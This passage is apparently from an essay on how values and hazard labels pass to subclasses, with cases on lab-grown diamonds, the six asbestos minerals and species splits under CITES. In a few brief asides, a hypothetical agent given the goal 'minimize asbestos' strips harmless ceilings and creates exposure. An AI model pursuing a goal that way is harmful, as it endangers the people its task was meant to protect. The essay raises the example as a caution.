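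The FTC extended the definition but withheld most of the words that imply value. Its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) bar sellers from describing a manufactured stone as "real", "genuine", "natural" or "precious", and require them to make clear that it was not mined. Sara Yood of the Jewelers Vigilance Committee, a trade body that advises on the law, told National Jeweler that "diamond" with no qualification therefore still means a natural stone.

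The same document treats other gems differently. A seller may use "ruby" on its own only for a mined stone. A "pearl" must have formed without any human help, so those that farmers start by planting a bead in an oyster are "cultured pearls". The FTC thus defines diamond by composition and pearl partly by origin. Both definitions fit its job of preventing deception, because whether a word deceives depends on what buyers assume when they read it. The commission had to judge only that enough buyers care about origin for a seller's silence to mislead them, without deciding what a laboratory diamond is worth.

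The trade has not agreed on what to call laboratory-grown diamonds. The FTC removed "synthetic" from its suggested terms because the word was likely to confuse consumers, and it regards the word as deceptive when a seller uses it to imply that a competitor's stones are not actual diamonds. In 2026 CIBJO, the international jewellery confederation, decided to use only "synthetic" in its own rulebooks. The FTC's next review is due in 2028.

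### Grades made for natural stones

GIA created its colour and clarity scales for natural diamonds in the 1940s. The colour scale runs from D (colourless) down to Z, and clarity depends on how visible the flaws are under magnification. Mined diamonds vary widely on both scales, and stones near the top are unusual.

By contrast, GIA's research chief Tom Moses said in *Change reflects narrow color and clarity range of the manufactured product* (2025) that more than 95 percent of laboratory-grown diamonds entering the market fall into a very narrow range of colour and clarity. GIA has therefore called them only "Premium" or "Standard" since October 2025. Under GIA's *Quality assessment for D-to-Z laboratory-grown diamonds* (2025), a Premium stone must have D colour, at most very, very slight flaws, and excellent polish and symmetry. A round one must also have an excellent cut. A Standard stone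 may have a colour as low as J and slightly more visible flaws. GIA gives no assessment to anything worse, and it engraves "Laboratory-Grown" on the edge of each stone it assesses.

The narrow range alone is a weak reason for new words. A school where nearly every pupil gets an A might want a harder examination, but it could still call the grade an A. GIA's president, Pritesh Patel, gave another reason: the old terms were for natural diamonds, and these are a manufactured product. The best case for the change combines the two reasons. A mined stone with D colour is both colourless and rare, and buyers paid for both qualities. A laboratory stone with D colour is just as colourless but not rare, so the old grade would have implied a rarity it lacks.

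### What the laboratory stone lacks

A laboratory-grown diamond has the appearance and hardness of a natural one. Anyone who values diamonds for those properties can apply the union rule without hesitation, and many buyers seem to. Jhaveri, a jewellery retailer, said in a Fortune interview (November 2025) that she thought millennials don't care whether a stone is natural as long as they get the look they want. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the sales figures support her. IBTimes UK's *Natural Diamonds Hit Century Lows* cites a survey in which 61 percent of couples who married in 2025 had chosen an engagement ring with a laboratory-grown centre stone. In the United States, sales of laboratory-grown engagement rings rose 31 percent that year while sales of natural ones fell 4 percent, according to National Jeweler.

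A laboratory-grown diamond lacks a natural origin, and better manufacturing can't supply one. Some buyers like the idea of a stone older than most life on Earth. Others would pay to avoid a mined stone, and for them the laboratory stone is better. They may be too optimistic about factories, since growing diamonds takes a lot of energy, often from coal. Origin can thus count for or against the new subclass, depending on the buyer.

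Diamonds have also lost their rarity. The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*, which summarizes an investigation by the New York Times's product-review site Wirecutter, reports that world output of jewellery-quality laboratory diamonds grew from about six million carats in 2020 to more than 60 million in 2025. De Beers, the mining company that dominated the trade for most of the twentieth century, has responded by advertising the rarity and natural imperfections of mined stones. Flaws have lowered a diamond's grade for decades, but now they also mark its origin. De Beers would like diamond buyers to learn to want them, as jade buyers learned to want a green that nephrite lacks.

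An engagement ring is also a signal. A large diamond used to show that the giver was rich or had made a sacrifice, because otherwise the giver could not easily afford one. The signal weakens once a stone that looks identical costs a fraction as much. SBS News reports that ring owners on social media now ask whether their diamond looks too big. To many people, a large stone suggests that it was grown in a laboratory, and a couple with a mined one can't correct that impression without telling everybody. The laboratory stone therefore doesn't inherit the diamond's old value as a signal, and it also reduces that value for the mined stone.

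### Why scarcity value does not transfer

The union rule treats *v* as fixed, but a value that rests on scarcity can change because it depends on how many such things exist. Examining a single stone cannot reveal that number.

Suppose a collector values each diamond at $1,000,000 divided by the number of diamonds in existence. There are 100, all mined, so each is worth $10,000 to her. Then a factory makes 900 more. She can count them in two ways:

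- If she counts all diamonds together, there are 1,000 of them, and every diamond, mined or not, is worth $1,000.
- If she counts the two kinds separately, a mined diamond is still worth $10,000 and a laboratory diamond about $1,111.

The union rule would value a laboratory stone at $10,000, but neither way of counting does. This holds for any formula in which value falls as the number of stones rises. If she counts mined and laboratory stones together, the value of all of them falls. If she counts them separately, the laboratory stones are worth less than the mined ones whenever there are more of them, and a factory can always make more.

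The union rule can also err in the other direction, as with the stamp from two printings, because a scarcity value depends on whether the stock has divided or grown. Without the factory, if the original 100 stones had proved to be 50 of one kind and 50 of another, a collector who counted the kinds separately would value each stone at $20,000, while the union rule would leave it at $10,000.

The collector's first way of counting may be closer to what the market has done. Randall (2026) reports in *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* that natural diamond prices are 51 percent below their post-pandemic peak and that a once-unified market is dividing into two categories, with mid-range natural stones the most exposed. De Beers has suspended production at South Africa's biggest diamond mine. Laboratory stones are only one cause. Fortune (2025) also blamed inflation, a slowdown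 in luxury goods, weaker demand in China and a shortage of marriage proposals after the pandemic.

The same article says that De Beers began 2024 with $2 billion worth of diamonds in stock. Mined diamonds were therefore less scarce than they looked in shops, and part of the rarity that buyers paid for came from De Beers deciding how many to sell. Buyers who wanted something rare in nature and buyers who wanted something few other people owned may both have got a little less of what they wanted than they thought.

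### What prices can show

In 2026, a one-carat laboratory diamond cost $792 on average in American shops, and an equivalent natural one cost $4,661, nearly six times as much, according to figures from the analytics firm Tenoris reported by the Jerusalem Post. In July 2026, JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Prices Show Signs of Stabilizing* reported that laboratory prices were still falling, though more slowly.

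Prices depend on supply as well as demand, so the price gap doesn't show that people care six times as much about a mined diamond. Water is cheap because it is plentiful, even though people can't live without it. Laboratory diamonds became cheap mostly because factories learned to make them in quantity. Their wholesale price has fallen 96 percent since 2020, which is no reason to think their owners love them less. A bride who paid $792 for hers would happily have paid $4,000, so the price doesn't show how much she loves the ring.

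Choices between the two stones are better evidence. A couple who know that both look the same and still pay $4,661 for the mined stone must think that something other than looks is worth at least the $3,869 difference. A couple who choose the laboratory stone show that origin, rarity and the rest are worth less than $3,869 to them, or that they can't spare the money. They may still care somewhat about these things, and some of them would probably buy the mined stone if the gap shrank to $200. Market figures therefore put only a loose limit on what the extra features are worth to each buyer, because the averages cover stones of differing quality and not every buyer is well informed.

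The same caution applies to spinel. A buyer may find it just as beautiful as ruby and be delighted that so few others have noticed, because she can pay less for it. The union rule is correct for her, despite spinel's lower price.

Some buyers, though, care about the price itself. A man who wants a ring to prove that he spent three months' salary values it for what it costs, and an investor who plans to sell the stone in ten years values it for what it will fetch. If the price of laboratory diamonds falls by half, a laboratory diamond is worth half as much to the investor, even though it sparkles as much as before.

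## Asbestos: one hazard label for six minerals

Like "jade", "asbestos" is a commercial name for several different minerals, but people now fear what it names. Manufacturers used the name for strong, fibrous minerals that do not burn, and put them in insulation, brakes, cement pipes and floor tiles. Breathing the fibres can cause asbestosis, which scars the lungs, and several cancers, including mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. *Increased Standardised Incidence Ratio of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma in Taiwanese Asbestos Workers* cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that exposure at work kills about 107,000 people a year.

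Asbestos is a name for six minerals, and some seem to be far more dangerous than others. The union rule applies here to a negative value, so all six count as being as bad as asbestos was.

### Two families of fibre

Chrysotile belongs to the serpentine family. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* describes it as a sheet silicate that rolls up into tiny hollow tubes, and says it accounts for 90 to 95 percent of the asbestos used in the United States. The other five (crocidolite, amosite, anthophyllite, tremolite and actinolite) are amphiboles, in which the silicate forms chains.

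A fibre seems to be dangerous mainly because of its shape and durability. It has to be thin enough to travel deep into the lung and tough enough to stay there. According to Bernstein, in *Health risk of chrysotile revisited*, acid from the immune cells that clear particles from the lungs breaks chrysotile into short pieces, while amphibole fibres survive. In inhalation experiments that did not overload the lungs with dust, long amphibole fibres reached the cavity around the lungs within seven days, but long chrysotile fibres never did. *Fiber burden and asbestos-related diseases*, a review of reviews, includes an analysis in which fibres longer than 10 micrometres were more potent than short ones. Chemistry may matter too. Cox, Bogen and colleagues (2023) point out that crocidolite and amosite contain a lot of iron, and discuss how iron might injure cells.

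### How much the types differ

The standard comparison is by Hodgson and Darnton (2000), in *The quantitative risks of mesothelioma and lung cancer*. They collected mortality studies of asbestos workers that gave at least an average exposure for each group. Exposure is measured in fibre-years, where one fibre-year is a year's work in air containing one fibre per millilitre. They compared deaths per fibre-year between groups that had worked with different types of asbestos. For mesothelioma, the risks from chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite were in a ratio of roughly 1:100:500.

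This ratio is based on mesothelioma deaths per fibre-year of exposure, as a percentage of the deaths expected from all causes. The percentage was about 0.5 in the crocidolite groups, about 0.1 in the amosite groups and about 0.001 in the chrysotile groups.

Hodgson and Darnton were less sure about lung cancer. A fibre-year of either amphibole raised lung cancer deaths by about 5 percent. Their best estimate for chrysotile was 0.1 percent and their highest reasonable estimate was 0.5 percent. By these estimates, the amphiboles were 10 to 50 times as potent. The uncertainty arose because, among workers exposed to chrysotile, textile workers in Carolina had far more lung cancer for their exposure than miners in Quebec.

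The 500-fold difference in mesothelioma risk between crocidolite and chrysotile overstates the difference in total deaths, because lung cancer is much more common than mesothelioma. If lung cancer normally causes 6 percent of the deaths in a group, a fibre-year of chrysotile adds 0.1 percent of that 6 percent, or 0.006 percent of all deaths. Mesothelioma adds another 0.001 percent, for a total of 0.007 percent. For crocidolite, lung cancer adds 0.3 percent and mesothelioma 0.5 percent, for a total of 0.8 percent. Crocidolite is therefore about 115 times as deadly as chrysotile, or about 26 times with the higher estimate for chrysotile. These figures also imply six extra lung cancers for every mesothelioma among chrysotile workers, close to the imprecise average of 6.1 in *Estimating the asbestos-related lung cancer burden from mesothelioma mortality*.

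Darnton (2023), in *Quantitative assessment of mesothelioma and lung cancer risk*, updated the comparison with longer follow-up and newer studies. The mesothelioma figures for crocidolite and amosite hardly changed (0.51 and 0.12 percent), but chrysotile now had two figures, 0.01 percent in textile mills and 0.0011 percent elsewhere. Crocidolite is thus about 50 times as potent as chrysotile in textile mills and more than 400 times as potent as chrysotile elsewhere. For lung cancer, the chrysotile groups ranged from 0.053 percent per fibre-year at the Balangero mine in Italy to 4.8 percent in the South Carolina mills, above the 4.3 percent for crocidolite and amosite combined.

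A separate rule for chrysotile would therefore have to specify which chrysotile it covers. A likely reason for the difference is that textile mills wanted long fibres, which are easier to spin and apparently more harmful to the lungs.

### Old dust counts and impure ore

All these estimates depend on decades-old measurements of the air workers breathed. Hygienists in Quebec counted all kinds of dust particles, and researchers later converted those counts to fibre counts. *Updates on exposure estimation for the Québec cohort* reports the criticism that this conversion may have biased the estimates. It also cites Lenters and colleagues, who proposed five quality criteria for chrysotile studies and argued that few lung cancer studies had good enough exposure data.

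If the conversion overstated the miners' exposure by a factor of ten, chrysotile would look ten times safer than it is. Correcting that error would shrink the mesothelioma gap from 500-fold to 50-fold, which is still very large, but it could remove most or all of the lung cancer gap. The criticism therefore weakens the lung cancer estimates much more than the mesothelioma estimates.

Other evidence for a difference in mesothelioma risk does not depend on old dust counts. In *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain*, Gilham, Rake and colleagues counted amphibole fibres in lung tissue and found that mesothelioma risk rose with the count. (Chrysotile breaks up in the lungs, so tissue sampled years later is poor evidence of its effects.) In Quebec, McDonald (1997) found that mesothelioma risk differed between mining areas but did not seem to depend on how much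 dust people had breathed. Lung tissue from the area with more mesothelioma contained much more tremolite, an amphibole found in the local chrysotile ore.

That suggests that tremolite could cause much of the mesothelioma in chrysotile workers. If pure chrysotile caused no mesothelioma, and one fibre in a hundred were an amphibole as potent as amosite, the mixture would have a potency of 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.0012 percent, close to Darnton's figure of 0.0011 percent for chrysotile outside the textile mills. But nobody knows whether tremolite is as potent as amosite, and the Quebec paper cites a calculation from the composition and dimensions of fibres that gives chrysotile a very low potency of its own.

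Experience with mixed asbestos misled people much as cooking mushrooms by the handful misled the cook. According to IERF (2026), a submission to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the United States consumed about 560,000 tons of asbestos in 1980, of which 6.6 percent was amosite and crocidolite. If people had breathed the types in those proportions, then by Hodgson and Darnton's ratio, that 6.6 percent would have caused between 88 and 97 percent of the resulting mesotheliomas. Workers would have been right to fear the mixture, but their deaths would have been weak evidence about the other types, which made up most of it.

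### One rule or several

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, rated the risk from chrysotile as small compared with crocidolite in its 1973 report, according to Roe (1978) in *Asbestos*, a review of IARC's second report on the subject. The second report listed new evidence against chrysotile and no longer suggested that it was less hazardous, which Roe called a significant change. According to *Prevention of Asbestos Exposure in Latin America*, IARC's most recent evaluation, in 2009, found sufficient evidence that all six forms cause cancer in humans, specifically mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary.

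The asbestos label covers all six minerals because each can cause cancer, though one could be a hundred times as likely to cause it as another. IARC classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence, so two substances in its top class can have very different potencies.

The practical case for one rule is strong. Commercial chrysotile usually contains some amphibole, so workers usually breathe both. A builder drilling into a ceiling can't see which type is in it, and the usual method of counting airborne fibres, phase contrast microscopy, doesn't identify the mineral. The diseases take decades to appear, so a country that wrongly relaxed its rules for chrysotile would not discover the mistake until a generation of workers had been exposed.

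Public health bodies, trade unions and victims' groups make most of these arguments. They want to prevent disease, though lawyers who sue on behalf of victims also gain if courts treat every fibre as equally to blame. Chrysotile producers benefit from the opposing view and have paid for some of the research on chrysotile's low potency, including early work on the Quebec miners. Companies facing lawsuits benefit if experts can attribute the disease to another company's amphibole. Support for the potency gap also comes from outside the industry. Hodgson and Darnton both worked for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

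Separate rules have something to offer workers too. The American workplace limit is 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre of air for all six types. Someone who spent forty years at that limit would accumulate four fibre-years. Assuming that risk is proportional to exposure, which is only roughly true, Darnton's figures imply the following mesothelioma deaths for every 1,000 deaths expected from all causes:

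| Type of fibre | Mesothelioma deaths |
|---|---|
| Crocidolite | 20 |
| Amosite | 5 |
| Chrysotile, textile mills | 0.4 |
| Chrysotile, elsewhere | 0.04 |

A limit that protects workers exposed to chrysotile fairly well would leave those exposed to crocidolite in real danger. Applying a single limit to every type is cautious only if it is based on the most dangerous type. A limit based on the average danger of the old mix, which was mostly chrysotile, would be too lenient for crocidolite.

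### What the United States has banned

EPA has treated the types separately because of how people use them, not how dangerous they are. EPA (2024) explains that the agency first reviewed only ongoing uses, and it left out the other five types because only chrysotile had any. A court ruled in 2019 that EPA could not ignore "legacy" asbestos, the material already in buildings. EPA banned the ongoing uses of chrysotile in March 2024, and that November it found that asbestos of all types, including legacy uses, posed an unreasonable risk.

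EPA has not yet issued a rule based on the second finding. In June 2026, it said it would propose one by June 3, 2027, and asked builders, building owners and others for more information on exposure. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization objected in *EPA Delays Part 2 Asbestos Rule Until 2027* (2026) that Americans needed the rule sooner.

The chrysotile ban survived a challenge on November 19, 2026. According to Judge Engelhardt's opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), chemical industry associations thought the ban went too far, the steelworkers' union wanted interim protection for more workers, and health groups and firefighters wanted EPA to ban other types and uses of asbestos as well. The court dismissed all the petitions without deciding whether the ban was right, because none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning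 a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that the same court had struck down EPA's previous ban two years after the agency issued it in 1989.

The new ban covers only chrysotile, probably the least dangerous of the commercial types. Banning imports of the commercial amphiboles would prevent very little exposure because, according to IERF, nobody mines them any more. People are now exposed to them mostly during demolition.

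### Libby and the list of six

Most of the fibre at a mine near Libby, Montana, was not on the regulators' list of six minerals. From the 1920s until 1990, the mine produced vermiculite, a mineral used in insulation and garden soil. The ore contained amphibole fibres, and *In vitro determinants of asbestos fiber toxicity* gives their composition as 83 percent winchite, 11 percent richterite and 6 percent tremolite, the only one of the three on the list.

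Sullivan (2007), in *Vermiculite, Respiratory Disease, and Asbestos Exposure in Libby, Montana*, followed 1,672 people who had worked with the vermiculite and compared their deaths with those of white men in the United States. The workers died of asbestosis at about 166 times the expected rate, cancer of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) at 23 times and lung cancer at 1.7 times. Exposure extended beyond the mine. Homeowners in several countries still have Libby vermiculite in their attics, and *An Evaluation of Potential Occupational Exposure to Asbestiform Amphiboles* reports more than 100 million amphibole structures per square centimetre of bark on nearby trees.

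Darnton estimated the mesothelioma potency of the Libby mixture at 0.03 percent per fibre-year, a quarter of the figure for amosite but about 27 times the figure for chrysotile outside the textile mills. The mixture, which consisted mostly of unlisted minerals, was therefore much more dangerous than chrysotile, the listed mineral that made up most of the world's asbestos.

The list was only partly to blame. Much of the exposure happened before there were serious limits on asbestos, and the tremolite alone would have justified action. But a company that applied the union rule perfectly to the six minerals could still have exposed people to winchite, which is not one of them.

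The union rule covers only the named subclasses, here the six minerals on the list, but people wanted protection from everything that sheds long, thin, durable fibres into the air they breathe. Winchite from Libby shed such fibres but was not on the list. The list would match the hazard only if mineral dealers had found a commercial use for every dangerous fibre.

A list is easier to apply than a definition based on fibre properties. A laboratory can test a sample for tremolite, whereas "long", "thin" and "durable" need thresholds, which a manufacturer could dispute for years. EPA has compromised by making the list longer. Its *Risk Evaluation for Asbestos Part 2* adds Libby amphibole, including its winchite and richterite, to the original six minerals. The longer list would cover a future case like Libby only if the fibres were of a listed mineral. It omits erionite, a fibrous mineral that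 has caused mesothelioma in Turkish villages and is neither a serpentine nor an amphibole.

### Nephrite in Taiwan

In Taiwan, the chemical definition went wrong in the opposite way. Nephrite is made of tremolite and actinolite, whose asbestos forms are both on the list of six. Nephrite's matted fibres hold together in a solid mass, but asbestos fibres separate and float away as dust.

Both forms came from Fengtian, in eastern Taiwan. *Prediction of pneumoconiosis by serum and urinary biomarkers in workers* describes Fengtian as the main source of nephrite jade in its county and reports that mines there produced chrysotile, tremolite and actinolite asbestos from 1938 to 1985. The asbestos miners at first dumped the jade as waste. They sorted similar minerals by whether the rock separated into usable fibres, which was a better guide to the danger than its chemical formula.

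A ban on tremolite in every form would therefore prohibit jade bangles for no benefit, because a bangle sheds no dust. But exempting nephrite altogether would also be a mistake, because the same paper cites studies in which workers who cut and ground the stone released asbestos-like fibres, raising their risk of lung disease. These workers need dust extraction and masks however the stone is legally classified. Taiwan first limited asbestos in workplace air in 1981 and reached a total ban in 2018, according to *Transnational Dynamics Amid Poor Regulations*. A jade workshop can comply with such a ban and still have dangerous fibres in its air.

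If someone applied the union rule to jade and to tremolite separately, nephrite would inherit a high value from jade and a bad one from tremolite. This conflict is easy to resolve because people admired the solid stone but feared the dust. A nephrite bangle can therefore keep its high value while its cutter wears a mask to avoid inhaling the dust.

### Extending a prohibition and extending a goal

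Prohibiting a harmless subclass usually wastes less than pursuing a worthless one. Suppose an engineer can choose between a gasket made with a suspect fibre and a safe substitute that costs $200 more. If the fibre is harmless, buying the substitute wastes $200. If we put the loss from a death at $10 million, the substitute is worth buying whenever the chance that the gasket kills somebody is above 1 in 50,000. She can judge this without knowing the fibre's potency precisely.

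The agent that spent its whole budget on 300 worthless Bs lost everything it could have achieved. A mistaken prohibition on B still lets the agent spend its budget on the next best option, so it loses only the difference in value between the two. It also has no reason to produce more Bs. Prohibitions can also accumulate without competing, because someone can avoid six minerals as easily as one, while a person pursuing six goals has to divide her time and money among them.

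The size of the loss depends on the available alternatives, which change over time. A total ban on asbestos in 1980 would have forced American industry to replace 560,000 tons a year, some of it used where fire was a serious danger. By 2026, IERF reports, consumption was down to about 300 tons of chrysotile. The remaining users included makers of chlorine, which cities use to disinfect drinking water. EPA gave industries between several months and several years to stop, and an immediate ban could have done harm. When no substitute exists, as with a medicine that is the only treatment for a disease, extending a prohibition to a harmless subclass can lead to deaths.

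The advantage also disappears if a designer turns the prohibition "do not use asbestos" into the goal "minimize the amount of asbestos in the world." An agent with that goal would strip every old ceiling that contained asbestos. EPA says that asbestos in a building poses no risk to the people inside as long as nobody disturbs it, so the agent would create exposure where there had been none. The more minerals its makers had added to the list, the more ceilings it would strip.

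## Protected species that prove to be two

Wildlife law also works from lists of names, and taxonomists keep dividing the species on those lists. In 1999 the United States listed the flatwoods salamander, which lives in south-eastern pine woods, as threatened. In 2007 Pauly and colleagues proposed that it was two species, the frosted and the reticulated flatwoods salamander. The Federal Register (2009), the government's journal of regulations, says officials agreed because the Apalachicola River drainage separates the two, as it separates eastern and western populations of many other animals.

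The law had promised to protect one species, and now there were two. Nobody had yet asked whether each of them needed protection.

### How protection passes down in American law

The federal regulations contain a short version of the union rule. As the Animal Legal & Historical Center reproduces them, the listing of a taxon (any named group of organisms, such as a species or a genus) "includes all lower taxonomic units". An older edition, U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1997), gives gibbons as an example. The government had listed the genus *Hylobates* as endangered, so every species, subspecies and population in it also counted as endangered. If taxonomists divide one of those species, both resulting species are still in *Hylobates* and stay listed without further action.

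The sentence about lower units covers subdivisions of a listed group but not animals moved out of it. Taxonomists have since moved several gibbons out of *Hylobates* into genera of their own.

The salamander raised a similar difficulty, because neither new species is a lower unit of the other. The frosted salamander kept the old scientific name, *Ambystoma cingulatum*, and the reticulated one became *Ambystoma bishopi*. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which administers the list, did not take the reticulated salamander to have lost its protection in 2007, though a developer who read the list literally might have argued that it had. The Service's *Determination of Endangered Status for Reticulated Flatwoods Salamander* (2009), the rule that divided the listing, still describes the undivided flatwoods salamander as "currently threatened".

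Both species provisionally kept the old protection while the Service reviewed each one separately. In August 2008 it proposed the split and analysed the threats to the reticulated salamander, and a month later it added an analysis for the frosted salamander (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008). The final rule of February 2009 raised the reticulated salamander to endangered and left the frosted one as threatened.

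American law is stricter about listing a whole group in the first place. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factors for listing, delisting, or reclassifying species* (2003), the government may list a group above the level of species only if it finds every species in the group endangered or threatened. If officials have followed that requirement, they have already looked at every known species in a listed genus before the union rule applies to any later split.

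### The treaty's rule

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, or CITES, has 185 parties and lists species in three appendices. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025), Appendix I allows international trade in a species only in exceptional circumstances, and Appendix II requires controls that keep trade sustainable. Adding a species to either takes a two-thirds majority. Appendix III is for species that a single country regulates at home and wants help with abroad.

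CITES's *Resolution Conf. 12.11 (Rev. CoP19)* says that adopting a new checklist of names does not by itself change the status of any animal or plant. If redefining a species would add others to the lists or remove some, the treaty's scientific committees are to recommend an amendment "so that the original intent of the listing is retained". The resolution also tells the parties not to adopt a classification that is still under discussion. CITES's *Nomenclature of Appendix-III listings* (2025) explains that when a species is split off from one in Appendix I or II, it stays in its parent's Appendix under its new name.

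Once the parties to CITES accept that a protected species should be split, protection passes automatically to every daughter species. The parties don't have to review these species first, though they can vote later to move one to another appendix or remove it from the appendices.

"Original intent" refers to the animals that the parties meant to cover. The resolution accepts the name of the Tapanuli orangutan, which zoologists separated from the Sumatran orangutan in 2017. Earlier votes to protect Sumatran orangutans had therefore protected these apes too. The resolution also accepts the name of a snub-nosed monkey that zoologists described from northern Myanmar in 2011, and no earlier vote can have been about that population in the same way. The orangutan is an example of mixed experience, and the monkey is an example of late arrival. The treaty's committees have noticed this difference,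 and an older CITES report warned that listing a whole genus or family could widen the original proposal's scope if a newly described species was a true new species.

Appendix III needs a different rule because only the country that listed a species can remove it. Suppose a country lists a frog, and taxonomists then find that the frogs across the border are a separate species. If the listing still covers the separate species, no country where it lives can withdraw it. If the listing no longer covers it, exporters gain a motive to fund taxonomic work that splits species. The treaty's nomenclature specialists described the temptation as "split the species taxonomically and you no longer have to be concerned" about permits. In December 2025 the parties adopted a procedure for the treaty's secretariat to tell the listing country about the change and encourage it to revise its entry. This is similar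 to having a diamond maximizer ask its programmers about carbon-14.

### Two African elephants

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which rates species by their risk of extinction but has no legal force. Until March 2021 it treated African elephants as one species and rated them Vulnerable. It then assessed them as two species. It rated the savanna elephant, which had declined by at least 60 percent in 50 years, Endangered, and the forest elephant, which had declined by more than 86 percent in 31 years, Critically Endangered. The two species together numbered about 415,000, according to a 2016 count.

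The split partly revealed how badly off the forest elephant was, since the more numerous savanna elephants had hidden its collapse in the average. But the split can't explain why both species received a worse rating than the old combined one. A total cannot fall by a smaller percentage than both of its parts over the same period, so newer data or a different period must account for some of the change.

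The treaty, CITES, took longer to adopt the split. It already listed all African elephants in Appendix I as *Loxodonta africana*, except those of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, which were in Appendix II with conditions. CITES's *Taxonomy and nomenclature of African elephants (Loxodonta spp.)* (2025) set out three ways to record the split: name each species, name only the genus *Loxodonta*, or combine the two. In December 2025 the parties chose a combination, so Appendix I now covers the whole genus except the savanna elephants of those four countries, which remain in Appendix II. A genus listing also covers hybrids, which a customs officer could otherwise find hard to place under either species name.

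Every elephant stayed in the same Appendix. The secretariat had concluded that none of the three options altered the scope of protection, because zoologists had traditionally put all African elephants in the one listed species. The change therefore needed no formal amendment, and without one, no country could enter a reservation, which is a legal opt-out. If the parties had treated the forest elephant as a new addition, a country that wanted to sell its ivory could have tried to exempt itself.

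Permits must now identify the species of each specimen. A government that exports hunting trophies must set a separate quota for each species and judge separately whether trade would harm it. In a country with both species, officials can no longer use healthy savanna herds to justify exports of forest elephant tusks. Reports of seized ivory still need not identify the species, because the tusks are hard to tell apart. The secretariat also recommended keeping the treaty's poaching statistics at the genus level so that analysts can compare them with past years.

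### Four giraffes

In August 2025 IUCN recognized four species of giraffe: northern, reticulated, Masai and southern. CITES, which still recognizes only one, put all giraffes in Appendix II in 2019. At the December 2025 CITES meeting, four countries (Namibia, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe) proposed removing the populations of eight southern African countries from the appendix, arguing that scientists now regarded these animals as a different species, the southern giraffe.

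The treaty's nomenclature specialists replied in CITES (2025) that the proposal had to be read as covering national populations of the one giraffe species the treaty recognized. They also pointed out that the new species boundaries were unsettled. The proposal counted the giraffes of Malawi and Zambia as southern, but a 2018 study had assigned both populations to the Masai giraffe, and a 2021 study had assigned Zambia's to the Masai giraffe and Malawi's to the southern giraffe. Malawi was one of the eight countries, so if the 2018 classification was right, the proposal would have taken Masai giraffes off the list by mistake.

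Opponents were more worried about enforcement. The International Fund for Animal Welfare, which campaigned against the proposal, said the listing had produced more than 1,500 trade records involving many thousands of bones, carvings and pieces of skin. An inspector can't easily tell which species a carved bone came from. The parties rejected the proposal.

The United States reached a more complicated result because it began with no giraffe listing. Campaign groups petitioned for one in 2017, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing the Giraffe* (2024) assessed the four species separately. It proposed to list the three subspecies of northern giraffe as endangered and the reticulated and Masai giraffes as threatened. It found that the southern giraffe did not qualify, but proposed to treat it as threatened because it looks like the others.

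All four would be on the list, as the union rule requires, but the southern giraffe would be there for an instrumental reason, to stop traders from passing off a northern giraffe's hide as a southern one's. If customs officers had a cheap and reliable test for giraffe species, that reason would disappear, but the northern giraffe would need protection as much as before.

Separate assessment made a large difference to the northern giraffe. Karmactive's *Giraffe Populations Drop 77% Since 1985* reports from the proposal that northern giraffes fell from 25,653 in 1985 to 5,919. The proposal also lists 15,985 reticulated giraffes, 99 percent of them in Kenya, and 45,402 Masai giraffes. In a single count of all giraffes, an equal increase in the south would have cancelled out the northern giraffe's loss of 19,734 animals.

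### Whether splitting helps the animals

Conservationists disagree about whether splitting species helps protect animals. Supporters argue that a rare species can go unnoticed when it is classed with a common one, as the northern giraffe was. The rule that recognized the reticulated salamander as a species also gave it a stronger listing.

Even with its own listing, the frosted salamander continued to decline. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that often sues the Service, says that biologists knew of 25 populations in 2009 and only nine by 2015. In 2019 the Service's own biologists recommended raising its status to endangered. The split may have made the decline easier to notice, but fire suppression, drought and disease still affected the salamanders.

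Splitting can also do harm. The southern African countries used it as an argument for dropping protection, and might have succeeded if the treaty had already adopted the four-species scheme. It can also make moving animals harder. The four countries with elephants in Appendix II may export live wild ones only to certain destinations, chiefly within the species' natural and historical range in Africa. With two species recognized, officials may have to work out which one used to live in a forest before sending elephants there. Managers of small, inbred populations have a similar problem if the nearest healthy animals now belong to another species, since many conservationists are reluctant to create hybrids.

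These cases show that a split can strengthen or weaken protection, but we can't tell from a few famous mammals and a salamander which effect is more common. Governments and charities watch every name change for elephants and giraffes, whereas a beetle or an orchid that splits may drop out of a regulation without anyone noticing. A fair test would have to include such species.

The treaty's committees face a related choice when they consider listing a whole genus or family. According to one CITES document, a broad listing directs effort to species that need no regulation, but under a narrow one traders may switch to unlisted relatives. Listing the entire group prevents the kind of omission that left winchite off the asbestos list, but officials must then issue permits for trade in every species in the group.

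### One species that counts as two

Under the union rule, when a species worth *V* proves to be two, each is worth *V* and the total is 2*V*. This caused no problem for CITES because its controls apply to individual specimens, so a tusk that needed a permit before the split still needs one. The doubling matters when someone divides a fixed sum of money among species.

Suppose a fund has $12 million to divide between the giraffe and the okapi, the giraffe's only close living relative. It values the two equally and gives each $6 million. It then learns that its giraffes are three species, the northern, reticulated and Masai. (Leave out the southern giraffe, on the ground that the fund supports only animals at risk.) The fund could respond in several ways, with these results in millions of dollars, rounded:

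| Scheme | Northern | Reticulated | Masai | All giraffes | Okapi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | – | – | – | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Full value to each species | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Old giraffe value in equal shares | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Old giraffe value by number of animals | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
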